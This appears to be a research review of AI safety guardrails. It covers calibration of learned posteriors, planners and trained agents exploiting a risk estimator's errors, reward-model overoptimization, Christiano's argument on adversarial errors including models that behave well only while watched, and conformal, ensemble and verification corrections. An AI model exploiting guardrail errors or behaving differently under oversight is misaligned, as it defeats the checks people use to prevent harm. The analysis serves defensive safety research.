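The audit covers only one robot, walking on flat ground in simulation, and the developers may have trained the released model on the recordings used in the audit. That would probably make the model look better than it is. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) found the same decline in coverage when it tested four versions of the model on two episodes that were not in the training data for three of them. The data file has 10,000 rows and no falls, but the rows yield only 20 separate eight-second trajectories that can count as independent trials. With 95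 per cent confidence, the absence of falls in 20 trajectories rules out only fall rates above about 14 per cent per trajectory.

Better training can delay the breakdown. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compares two models of the same type of robot on a recording held back from training. Both predicted the joint angles to within about 0.03 radians (1.7 degrees) for up to 32 steps, so a test of that length would hardly have distinguished them. But one model's predictions had collapsed by step 96, while the other's were still within about 0.08 radians at step 160.

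Calibration can also decline in models of patients. In *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on hospital records in six-hour steps and used its rollouts to predict medical outcomes. They rescaled the predicted probabilities using a separate group of patients. The probabilities still broadly matched the observed frequencies, but the calibration error generally grew as rollouts lengthened from one step to ten.

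### Comparing the network with the exact posterior

These studies all compare predictions with recorded outcomes, but the harm bounds require the learned posterior to be close to the exact one. Held-out error, meaning error on data kept back from training, measures how well a model matches the process that produced those data. In the example of the robot and the two doors, both theories fit the observations equally well. A network that has dropped the lethal theory therefore has the same held-out error as one that gives both theories their correct probabilities, and more data of the same kind would not reveal the difference. Conversely, even the exact posterior can predict new data badly if it is based on too few observations.

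On small problems, developers can measure how far a learned posterior is from the exact one. The exploding bandit has 1,024 theories, so they could train a network on it and compare every learned probability with the one from Bayes' rule. This would give the largest understatement factor across all theories, including those the network never samples. But the result may not carry over to larger problems, because Kim and colleagues found that a network can fit those much less well.

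Simulation-based calibration can test a network on larger problems. Developers draw a theory from the prior, simulate data from it, and have the network infer a posterior from those data. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) explains that the original theory is itself a draw from the exact posterior. If the network is accurate, that theory should therefore look like one of the network's own samples over many repetitions. For example, it should predict more harm than a sampled theory about as often as it predicts less. The paper also uses such simulations to correct a model's intervals so that they are roughly calibrated.

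A network that ignores the data and always returns the prior would pass this test perfectly, as *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) notes. If two theories each have a prior of one half, the network always gives each a probability of one half, and each is true in half the simulations. *Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference* (2021) describes this as a realistic failure. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) shows that for any error in the posterior, some test quantity that also depends on the data will reveal it, but computing the quantity it proves will always work requires the exact posterior.

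Simulations from the prior also rarely include improbable theories. A dangerous theory with a prior probability of one in a million will appear in about one in a million simulations. Developers can instead simulate many histories from that one theory, count how often the network abandons it, and compare the result with the floor in Proposition 4.2.

With a prior of 0.01 and $\delta$ of 0.05, the floor is again 0.0005. The exact posterior would fall below that in at most about 50 of 1,000 simulated histories. If the network's probability for the theory falls below it in 200, the network is almost certainly understating the theory's probability in most of those 200. Developers can run this test without knowing the exact posterior, but only for theories they can write down and simulate.

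## When a planner searches for the model's errors

The tests described so far measure a model's error on recorded, random or simulated cases. A planner's search tends to select actions that the model overrates, so the model's error on the chosen action can be much larger than its error on a typical one, even if the model has no bias.

### A thousand equally dangerous actions

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 changes to the settings of a water supply, each with a true 1 per cent probability of harm. For each change, the model estimates the log-odds of harm, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability of harm. The errors in these estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An audit of randomly chosen changes would find no bias and a typical error of a factor of 2.7 in the odds, in either direction.

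Suppose a planner chooses among 1,000 actions, each with a true 1 per cent risk of harm, and the model's estimates of the natural log-odds of harm have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner picks the action with the lowest estimated risk, which is the one with the lowest error. That error averages −3.24, so the model understates the odds of harm for that action about 25-fold, putting the risk at about 0.04 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

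A guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 per cent should reject all 1,000 actions, but it accepts any action whose error is below −2.31, which is about one in 96. About ten actions therefore pass, and the chance that none passes is about 3 in 100,000. Even if the planner chooses among those ten by payoff instead of by estimated harm, the model has understated the odds of harm at least tenfold for the chosen action.

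| Candidates compared | Average error of the lowest estimate | Odds of harm too small by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | −1.54 | 4.7 |
| 100 | −2.51 | 12.3 |
| 1,000 | −3.24 | 25.6 |
| 10,000 | −3.85 | 47 |
| 1,000,000 | −4.86 | 129 |

The factor grows slowly because very large errors are rare under a normal distribution. A Laplace distribution with the same mean and standard deviation produces extreme errors more often. The lowest of 1,000 errors would then be about −4.8, and the odds would be about 120 times too small. A planner's safety margin therefore has to allow for the most extreme errors.

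### Correlated errors and unequal candidates

If the errors are correlated, the planner has less to select from. When every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the average error of the lowest estimate shrinks to $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times its value for independent errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the average error is −2.29 and the odds are 9.9 times too small. With a correlation of 0.9, the average error is −1.03 and the odds are 2.8 times too small.

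The part of the error that all actions share still remains. With a correlation of 0.9, about one model in six has a shared error that lowers every action's estimated odds of harm by a factor of at least 2.6. An audit of random actions can find this error because it shows up as a bias.

The effect also shrinks if the candidates differ in true harm, because some of the actions that look safest really are safer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how a selected option's apparent advantage divides between real merit and error. If the true values and the errors are independent and normal, with variances $\sigma_X^2$ and $\sigma_Z^2$, the expected share due to error is

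$$\frac{\sigma_Z^2}{\sigma_X^2+\sigma_Z^2}$$

Suppose the true log-odds of the 1,000 actions also have a standard deviation of 1. The lowest estimate is then on average 4.58 below the mean, and half of that gap is error. The chosen action's true odds of harm are about a tenth of a typical action's, but the model puts them at about a hundredth. If the true log-odds have a standard deviation of 3, only a tenth of the gap is error, and the model underestimates the odds by a factor of 2.8.

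Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). When three options are equally good and their estimates have errors of standard deviation 1, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, the shortfall is still 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart, and 0.07 when they are three units apart. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation mistake, so the curse fades more slowly than that paper suggested. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's objective. For a guardrail, the relevant quantity is the harm of the action that the planner selects.

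All these calculations assume that the planner selects for low harm. If it instead picks the action with the highest reward among those that pass the guardrail, and dangerous actions tend to have higher rewards, differences in true harm can make the selected action more harmful than a typical one.

### Where the pressure comes from

A planner can exploit a guardrail's errors without having any information about the guardrail. The planner in the example only sorts a list. Nothing in the planner represents deception or a wish to cause harm, so inspecting its goals would not reveal the problem.

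An agent trained against the guardrail can learn to exploit the guardrail's errors. Suppose developers reward an agent for completed tasks, and the guardrail blocks some of its proposals. Blocked proposals earn nothing, so training reinforces those that get through, including dangerous actions that the guardrail misjudges as safe. A training run may involve millions of attempts, and the agent keeps what it learned, so it may routinely propose such actions even when it considers only a few candidates at a time. This is why Bengio worries about learned loopholes in the risk estimator.

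In his seminar abstract, Bengio asked about a third possibility, that training the posterior could itself introduce an optimistic bias about harm. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) describes an optimistic bias that arises when someone chooses a decision by minimising an objective estimated from data. On average, the objective's estimated value for that decision is lower than its true value, for much the same reason that the lowest of 1,000 harm estimates is too low. But a posterior network minimises a training loss, not an estimate of harm, so the bias makes the network look more accurate than it is without necessarily making actions look safer.

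Harm estimates could still be too low in at least two ways. Some training objectives tend to drop low-probability modes, and Bengio's abstract describes the case where the true theory is "a minority voice" about harm. Dropping low-probability modes lowers the estimated harm on average if alarming theories are usually minorities, but would raise it if the minorities were usually reassuring.

Developers can also introduce the bias when they choose a network. Suppose a team trains ten networks and deploys the one that rejects the fewest useful actions. If each network's harm estimates are all off by the same amount, and that amount varies between networks with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, the chosen network will understate the odds of harm by a factor of about 4.7 on average. The team can accidentally select for this error even though the planner cannot, because the error is the same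 for every action the planner compares. The bias can arise through either the planner's selection or the team's, even if training does not aim at harm.

### How a missing theory attracts the search

Errors from a missing theory are correlated. In the earlier example, the network had lost the true theory C, and the remaining theories put the probability of harm at 0.0017 on average for an action that was 90 per cent likely to cause harm. Suppose C is the retired engineer's theory about the bypass pipe, and 20 of the 1,000 changes would send water through that pipe. The model understates the risk of each of the 20 by a factor of about 500.

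Suppose that another 80 changes are just as dangerous, but the remaining theories do predict their danger. All 100 dangerous changes have higher predicted payoffs than the 900 safe ones, perhaps because they relax pressure control. A random choice from all 1,000 changes would pick one of the 20 misjudged ones 2 per cent of the time. But the guardrail removes the 80 that the model predicts are dangerous, and the planner takes the highest payoff among the rest, so it always picks one of the 20. If payoff were unrelated to danger, the planner would pick one of the 20 only about 2 per cent of the time.

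A missing theory can also cause the model to misjudge similar actions together. A search that improves its candidates in small steps can then enter the misjudged region and stay there, because each step within it still looks like an improvement.

### Experiments with planners

In reinforcement learning, papers such as *RENEW* (2026) call this problem model exploitation. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) had earlier called it "planner overfitting" in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, and *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models* (2019) described planners that choose actions whose predicted rewards are far too optimistic.

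*Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) describes a task in which an agent swings a ball into a cup. A common failure was that the planner tried to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup. The paper concludes that a model's fit to data is not the main indicator of how well it will work for planning. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains part of the reason. Developers usually train a model on expert behaviour, but nothing keeps the planner's action sequences close to that behaviour. The planner can push the model into states that were rare or absent in training, where the model's errors are large.

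In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured what happens as the search gets longer. They used released world models that predict the future in a compressed representation of camera images. The planner samples 300 action sequences and keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes are closest to a goal image. It then samples 300 more that resemble those 30, and repeats this for 30 rounds. After every round, Tian and colleagues ran the current plan in the simulator to see whether it actually worked.

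On a task that required steering through a door in a wall, the success rate peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds. It fell to 39 per cent after 30 rounds and 28 per cent after 60, while the model's predicted cost kept falling. The planner had solved 122 of the 148 problems at some point during the 30 rounds, but its final plan failed on 64 of those 122. In every case where the researchers could compare a successful early plan with a failed final one, the model predicted a lower cost for the failed plan.

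In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner tested, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 per cent. Exploitation is therefore common in these systems but not inevitable, and the only way to find out how much a given planner exploits its model's errors is to test it.

The model's predicted cost barely distinguished failed plans from successful ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is random guessing, it scored 0.51 on the wall task and 0.55 on a task of moving a cube with a robot arm. Keeping every action within the range of the training data did not solve the problem either, because the model still mispredicted sequences of those actions. On the cube task, only 3 per cent of actions had been outside that range, and the share of lost problems stayed at 16 per cent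 after the restriction.

Tian and colleagues traced most of the failures on the wall task to a mistake in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model learned both rates and still had a normal validation loss. After they retrained it on corrected positions, the share of lost problems fell from 52 to 5 per cent.

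They also compared 50 candidate plans from the same round. On average, 85 per cent of a predicted difference in cost between two plans was real at round 10, but only 44 per cent was real at round 20. By then, the planner was choosing between plans mostly on the basis of the model's errors.

These experiments measured failure to reach a goal, not harm, and some systems can recover from such failures. When the planner on the wall task stopped each search after 10 rounds, observed the result and planned again, it succeeded in 88 per cent of cases by its second plan. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a pendulum-like task, over ten episodes for each of three training seeds. It suggests that the differences were probably small because the planning horizon was short and the system replanned at every step. Replanning is much less reassuring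 for a guardrail, because the first bad plan may already have burst the main.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect some exploitation. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from their true ranking. For systems with finitely many states and actions, it proves that any imperfect model is exploitable when the planner can choose from all policies that assign fixed probabilities to the actions in each state. The exceptions are when the model ranks every policy correctly, or when all the policies are equally good in the model or in reality. The theorem doesn't show that a planner will find a wrongly ranked pair or that the difference matters.

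The paper therefore also asks how long a planner can look ahead without a large mistake of this kind. Suppose each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and the model misjudges the probability of any one-step event by at most $\delta$. Then the model and reality can never disagree about two policies by more than $\varepsilon$ each, as long as the effective planning horizon is at most

$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

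If $\delta$ is 0.001 and $\varepsilon$ is 1, the horizon is about 33 steps. Making the model a thousand times more accurate extends the horizon to only 1,001 steps. If a safety claim requires the disagreement to be at most 0.001, even the more accurate model has a safe horizon of about 32 steps.

### Experiments with learned rewards

Researchers can study the same problem without a planner by optimising against a learned reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. In best-of-$n$, the simplest method, a language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. To avoid paying for human ratings, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then checked how the larger model scored the answers that the smaller ones selected.

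The true score rose at first and then fell as $n$ grew. Gao and colleagues fitted it with

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the original ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. The researchers chose this formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed its prediction up to $n = 60{,}000$.

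This decline is worse than the optimizer's curse alone would produce. If the reward model's errors were independent normal noise, selecting a higher predicted score would still raise the true score on average, though by less than predicted. Because the true score fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have a different distribution or that another mechanism was at work. The 25-fold figure for 1,000 actions could therefore be too optimistic for a real model.

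More training data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used them to select from up to 8,192 answers. The best true score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional to that, doubling the gain achieved with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is slow.

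Aouad and colleagues compare reward optimisation to choosing among independent normal draws, much as in the example of the 1,000 actions. According to their theory, the divergence from the original answers should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. This suggests that a guardrail test is valid only for the amount of search it covered. A planner that later compares a million candidates instead of a thousand needs a new test, even if the model hasn't changed.

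Most known cases of over-optimised rewards are harmless. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that this may change as systems become more capable. They prove that, under certain conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, but a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designers put an impractically large amount of information into the objective. In their example, an agent maintains the software for an energy grid. Random changes to the code would hardly ever pass review, so it takes competence to do serious damage. Their agent knows its environment perfectly, so the result concerns errors about what people value, not errors about physics. They also show that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount can produce good outcomes.

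### Limits on the total number of mistakes

Since nobody can predict which errors a search will find, a designer might assume that errors will occur at the worst possible times. Paul Christiano argued for this approach in *Handling adversarial errors* (2016). However long developers train a system, it will later meet features of the world absent from its training, so they can never be sure it has stopped making mistakes. But they can often prove a limit on the total number. Christiano therefore proposed building systems that can survive a small number of mistakes whenever they occur. He thought this would be easier than replacing supervised learning or understanding it well enough to control its errors.

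Bayesian updating limits how many mistakes a system can make if the true theory predicts every observation with certainty. Each time the system observes something it gave a probability of at most one half, Bayes' rule at least doubles the true theory's posterior. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the system can be surprised in this way at most ten times if the true theory's prior is 1/1,024. If each bit of description halves the prior, the limit for a theory 300 bits long is 300 surprises.

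The limit counts only mistakes that the system learns from. Christiano points out that if people review a random 1 per cent of decisions, the system makes about 100 bad decisions on average for each mistake counted. If developers stop training the system before release, it can repeat the same error forever, so there is no limit. The calculation also assumes an exact posterior, so it does not apply to a network that has lost the true theory.

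Christiano gives an example of how easily feedback can miss an error. A system is asked whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. A reviewer asks the same question about each half of the range and checks that the three answers are consistent. The reviewer then picks one half at random and repeats the process until a single number is left to check by hand. Suppose the system's only error is to treat 1 as prime. Its answers are all consistent, but its answer for the full range is wrong. The review reaches the number 1 in one of 8,000 runs on average, so the system will give about 8,000 wrong answers before anyone corrects it. Christiano concludes that reviewers need a way to direct attention to the cases most likely to be surprising.

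He also describes two ways in which errors could come at the worst time, though he calls both outlandish. Training might select a model that performs well only while its survival depends on it. Or a Bayesian system might give substantial probability to a theory that agrees with the true one about everything so far but predicts a sudden change, such as the end of a simulation. If the system acts on such a theory and the change does not come, the theory loses probability, so the strange behaviour can happen only a limited number of times.

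That is reassuring only if people can survive each mistake. A limit of 300 mistakes would be excellent for a spam filter, because each mistake does little harm and helps to prevent the next. If one mistake can poison a city's water supply, the first may cause harm that no later correction can undo. If it also destroys the records or incapacitates the people needed to correct the system, the feedback that the limit depends on stops. A planner makes early mistakes more likely, because its first search can select a misjudged action that might otherwise have come up by chance years later.

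For irreversible actions, an operator therefore needs a bound on the probability of a first mistake, not on the total number of mistakes. Trying an action at a small scale first can help, but a low-pressure trial of the new water settings might send no water through the bypass pipe and so leave it untested.

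## Choosing a correction and counting its cost

Rejecting every action would rule out a first mistake, but it would also make the AI system useless. A correction therefore has to stop dangerous actions without stopping too many safe ones. The earlier example with 1,000 candidate actions can show how many safe actions each correction stops. The model's estimates of the log-odds of harm have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the guardrail's threshold is 0.1 per cent. Suppose the planner also proposes some safe actions with a true risk of 0.01 per cent. With no correction, the guardrail rejects about 1 per cent of them, because their estimates happen to be too high.

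### Fixed margins and wider plausible sets

The simplest correction is to divide a threshold by a fixed factor. For the plausible set of Proposition 4.5, developers divide $\alpha$ by $\kappa$, the understatement factor for the true theory's posterior. This is practical when $\kappa$ is 1.33, but dividing by 20,000 lowers the threshold so far that the set includes theories that predict disaster without evidence. The guardrail then rejects everything, similar to how it rejected almost every arm of the exploding bandit when $\alpha$ was close to zero.

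The same happens when developers divide the harm threshold. A factor of 1.33 raises the share of safe actions rejected from 1 to 2 per cent. A factor of 25, which is about how far the model understated the odds of harm for the action that looked safest, raises it to 82 per cent. A factor of 20,000 lets almost no action pass. A fixed margin rejects many safe actions because it applies the correction needed for the worst estimate to every estimate.

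### Ensembles and pessimistic planning

An ensemble can add caution mainly where the model's predictions are uncertain. Developers train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and treat disagreement between them as a sign of error. The guardrail can then use the highest of their harm estimates.

Suppose five networks make independent errors. A dangerous action passes only if all five badly understate its risk. With one network, about ten of the 1,000 actions with a true risk of 1 per cent passed. With five, the chance that any of the 1,000 passes is about one in eight million, and the guardrail rejects only about 5 per cent of the safe actions.

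However, networks trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two networks on the same action have a correlation of 0.8, the chance that at least one dangerous action passes is about 72 per cent, and the guardrail rejects about 3 per cent of the safe actions. This is still a better trade-off than the fixed margin, but it is far from a guarantee. If all five networks have dropped the theory about the bypass pipe, their predictions agree and the ensemble gives no warning.

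Pessimistic planning maximises the predicted payoff minus a penalty proportional to the same disagreement, so the planner avoids actions whose payoff is uncertain. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a robot arm this way to pull the middle block out of a stack without dropping the others. The arm failed in 63 per cent of trials, and in 95 per cent when the size, weight and friction of the blocks varied. A large enough predicted payoff outweighs the penalty, and a model's errors can produce very large predicted payoffs. A hard limit on disagreement can't be outweighed in this way, but someone has to choose the limit.

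### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a popular way to choose such limits, because it requires no assumption about how good the model is. Suppose an engineer sets aside 99 past changes to the water supply and records how far the model understated the peak pressure in each. She uses the 90th smallest of these errors as a safety margin for the next change. If the next change comes from the same pool as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so the margin covers it with probability 90 per cent. In general, for $n$ held-out cases and an acceptable miss rate $\eta$, the margin is the $k$-th smallest error, where

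$$k = \lceil (1-\eta)(n+1) \rceil$$

The argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It also requires enough held-out cases that $k$ does not exceed $n$, which means at least 999,999 for a miss rate of one in a million.

The guarantee holds on average over cases. If one change in ten happens during an emergency, a margin with 90 per cent coverage could work in all ordinary conditions and fail in every emergency.

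A planner makes this worse because it does not choose at random. Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* that coverage on random cases gives no guarantee about the decision an optimiser returns. In a version of their example adapted to a pump and a valve, the pump speed $v$ and the valve opening $u$ both range from 0 to 1, and a main bursts if $u + v$ exceeds 1. The model ignores the valve and predicts a burst only if $v$ exceeds 1, so its error is $u$. A margin of 0.9 covers this error for 90 per cent of random settings, and the guardrail then permits pump speeds up to 0.1.

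A planner that optimises for fast pumps and open valves chooses $v = 0.1$ and $u = 1$. The sum is 1.1, so the main bursts every time, even though the margin covers 90 per cent of random settings. Raising the coverage to 99 per cent reduces the excess from 0.1 to 0.01, but the main still bursts. If the planner optimised for closed valves, it would never burst a main. Depending on what the planner optimises, the failure rate can be anything from 0 to 100 per cent at any level of coverage.

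Thind and colleagues found the same problem in experiments, including one on designing pipes for a water network. A margin that covered about 90 per cent of random inputs covered as few as 17 per cent of the decisions the optimiser returned.

Developers can also break the guarantee when they choose between models. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) explains that choosing the smallest of several individually valid prediction sets generally doesn't preserve validity. A team makes this mistake if it calculates margins for several models and deploys the least restrictive one.

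One possible repair is to give more weight to held-out cases that resemble the planner's choices. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that these weights are hard to calculate in practice, especially when each case has many dimensions. Thind and colleagues prove that in some situations the weights do not exist. An optimiser often returns a decision exactly on the boundary of what the guardrail permits, where random cases almost never fall. In two of their test problems, 64 and 70 per cent of the returned decisions were on the boundary.

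Thind and colleagues propose calibrating the correction on the planner's choices. Developers draw many objectives, such as different prices or demands, run the optimiser on each, and check in a simulator whether the returned decision is safe. They certify a margin only if the results show with high confidence that the failure rate meets the target. All the certified margins tested on new objectives met their targets. In 57 of 62 comparisons with other methods at equal cost, the correction produced no more unsafe decisions than the alternative.

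This is the right quantity for a guardrail, and the method applies to any fixed procedure whose outputs someone can check. But the method assumes that future objectives come from the same distribution and that the planner searches no harder than before. A target of one in a million would again require about three million harmless decisions. If the simulator omits the bypass pipe, every check will pass whether or not the decisions are harmless.

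### A filter for robots that combines these methods

Seo and colleagues combined an ensemble and a conformal limit in a safety filter that overrides a robot's dangerous actions. Their world model compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how each action will change that state. A classifier trained on labelled failures estimates whether a latent state represents a failure, such as a fallen tower.

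In unfamiliar situations, such a model may predict a safe outcome that is impossible. In one example, a simulated car drove into a forbidden region that was absent from the training data, and the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A filter that relies on this prediction lets the car drive on.

**Measuring uncertainty.** An ensemble of five or ten small networks predicts the next latent state, each giving a normal distribution $f_k$. The uncertainty $u$ is the entropy (a measure of spread) of the $K$ predictions pooled together, minus their average entropy:

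$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(f_k), \qquad H(f) = -\ln \int f(z)^2\,dz$$

This separates ignorance from ordinary noise. Suppose two networks predict values 2 units apart. If each prediction has a standard deviation of 1, $u$ is about 0.38. If each has a standard deviation of 10, the same gap is small relative to the noise, and $u$ is only about 0.005.

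To set the limit on $u$, Seo and colleagues took the 95th percentile of $u$ in each held-out trajectory (the 90th in the Jenga task described below) and applied conformal prediction to these values. The block-stacking task had 100 held-out trajectories, so the limit was the 96th smallest value. For a new trajectory of the same kind, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that at least 95 per cent of its steps fall below the limit. This guarantee restricts false alarms in familiar situations, but it doesn't restrict how many dangerous, unfamiliar situations the filter will miss, because the held-out data contain none.

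**Reachability analysis.** An action can be harmless in itself and still make a later failure unavoidable. The filter therefore learns a value for each latent state $z$:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Big\}$$

Here $\ell(z)$ is negative if the state is a known failure or if the uncertainty exceeds the limit, and $z'$ is the state the model predicts after action $a$. The minimum selects the worst moment, and the maximum assumes the robot acts as safely as possible from then on. A negative $V$ means the robot can no longer avoid failure or states where the uncertainty exceeds the limit. A reinforcement learning algorithm approximates $V$ from trajectories the model generates.

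If the value after a proposed action is high enough, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the filter substitutes the action it estimates to be safest. In an extended version, the robot stops and asks for help if even that action is too uncertain.

Seo and colleagues tested the filter on three tasks that use camera images. The first was a simulated car, for which they could calculate the correct answers. When the training data contained no failures, the filter classified 5 per cent of unsafe states as safe and 7 per cent of safe states as unsafe. Raising the limit by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states classified as safe to 56 per cent, while lowering it by 0.3 increased the share of safe states classified as unsafe to 15 per cent.

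In another version, the car had to avoid an obstacle after training on 1,000 expert trajectories and 50 random ones. A filter that ignored uncertainty accepted 30 per cent of unsafe states, while the full filter accepted 5 per cent. From 181 difficult starting points, the car stayed safe 63 per cent of the time with the simpler filter and 82 per cent with the full one. The two filters classified states equally well when the training data included 1,000 random trajectories, so measuring uncertainty helped most when the data contained few failures. Seo and colleagues knew that the area outside the arena was safe, so they switched off the uncertainty penalty there to prevent overcaution. An operator of a real system often would not know which areas are safe.

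The second task, done in simulation, used the stack of three blocks. The table gives results for the robot's standard policy over 1,000 random starts.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ignores uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained to be pessimistic, with no measure of uncertainty (COMBO) | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |
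| Full filter | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Full filter with a cruder measure of uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The full filter prevented ten more failures per 100 trials than the filter that ignores uncertainty, but left seven more trials unfinished. The cruder measure, which does not separate ignorance from noise, prevented another two failures but left another 20 trials unfinished. COMBO overrode more than half of the robot's actions, yet the robot failed as often as it did with no filter, so an overcautious filter is not necessarily safe.

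In the third task, a real robot arm played Jenga. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 8 per cent of replays with the full filter and 82 per cent with the version that ignored uncertainty. Every sequence was dangerous, so the test did not measure how many safe moves the filter would block.

Seo and colleagues do not claim a guarantee for the whole filter. They note that the model can be wrong in familiar situations too, and that the separate ensemble may not reflect the world model's real uncertainty. A failure rate of 20 per cent is also far higher than one in a million.

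### Sets of models and the worst case

A verifier can give a stronger guarantee if it checks the worst case across a set of models. The usual starting point is a Markov decision process, which lists the states a system can be in and the probability of each next state after each action. An interval Markov decision process replaces each probability with a range, and the verifier uses the most harmful values within those ranges.

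For example, suppose a learned model puts the probability that a main bursts in any given hour between 0.0005 and 0.002. Over 100 hours, the worst-case risk is about 18 per cent, so the verifier rejects the policy if the permitted risk is 10 per cent. But if the true hourly probability is 0.001, the real risk is only 9.5 per cent and the policy was acceptable. Narrower ranges would avoid this problem, which gets worse over longer horizons.

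Quantities such as pressure vary continuously, so the verifier first divides the system's possible states into a finite number of cells. It then builds an interval abstraction by finding, for each cell and action, the lowest and highest probability of moving to every other cell from any point inside. If these ranges are correct, the resulting bound on risk is sound, meaning that the true risk cannot exceed it. Smaller cells give tighter bounds but need more computation. Dividing ten quantities into 100 slices each produces $10^{20}$ cells.

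Critics object that a verifier must therefore either run out of time with some cases unchecked or depend on the quality of a coarse, learned abstraction. Dalrymple replies that a bound can be sound relative to a continuous model even after finite computation. If the bound is too loose to justify confidence in the proposed policy, the policy is never deployed, so the result is a useless system rather than a catastrophe. He concedes that existing verification methods will probably not scale well, and expects that AI systems will have to help find the proofs.

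He is right about looseness, and he identifies a real advantage over conformal prediction. If every interval contains the true probability, the bound holds for every policy at once, so a planner cannot find an exception by searching. The drawback is that the verifier may reject many safe policies.

But the argument does not apply when the interval excludes the true value. If the bypass pipe raises the hourly probability of a burst to 0.5, a proof based on the range from 0.0005 to 0.002 is still valid, but its conclusion about the real main is false, and an unsafe policy is accepted. Dalrymple expects most of the abstractions to be learned, so someone has to guarantee that the learned intervals contain the true values.

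The verifier can prove that an interval contains everything a neural network predicts for a cell, but not that the network is right. Statistical tests can help where trials are cheap and safe. But if 1,000 intervals all have to be right with 95 per cent confidence, each one needs about $9.9/p$ harm-free trials instead of $3/p$, where $p$ is the interval's upper limit on the probability of harm. The trials also have to include the worst conditions within each cell, and they support the intervals only while the real system stays the same. Where tests can't support the intervals, the guarantee comes from people who know how the system works and accept responsibility for the assumptions.

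### Models that people can audit

In an audited or physics-based model, engineers write down the mechanisms or check them line by line. This removes the errors introduced by training, and a physical law holds for unusual actions as well as typical ones. But auditors find a missing theory, such as the one about the bypass pipe, only if one of them thinks of it.

Coarse physical limits can help where detailed models fail. Suppose the pumps are the only source of pressure and every main can withstand several times the maximum pressure they can produce. Then no change of settings can burst a main through steady pressure, and proving this doesn't require a map of the pipes. The proof must still account for other mechanisms, such as the surge when a valve closes too quickly. If some old mains are weaker, the operator has to replace them or reject many settings that would have been safe.

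The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has committed £59 million to mathematical guarantees of this kind through its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple directed the programme before he became its technical adviser. The programme's original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could run safety-critical systems, such as energy networks, behind a "gatekeeper" that checked the AI's actions.

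The programme has since abandoned an £18 million machine learning project. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general progress in AI had been faster than he expected, so he thought many of the capabilities the project was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. The money went to tools for writing and checking formal models. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page from June 2026, the agency also dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment, and turned to cybersecurity.

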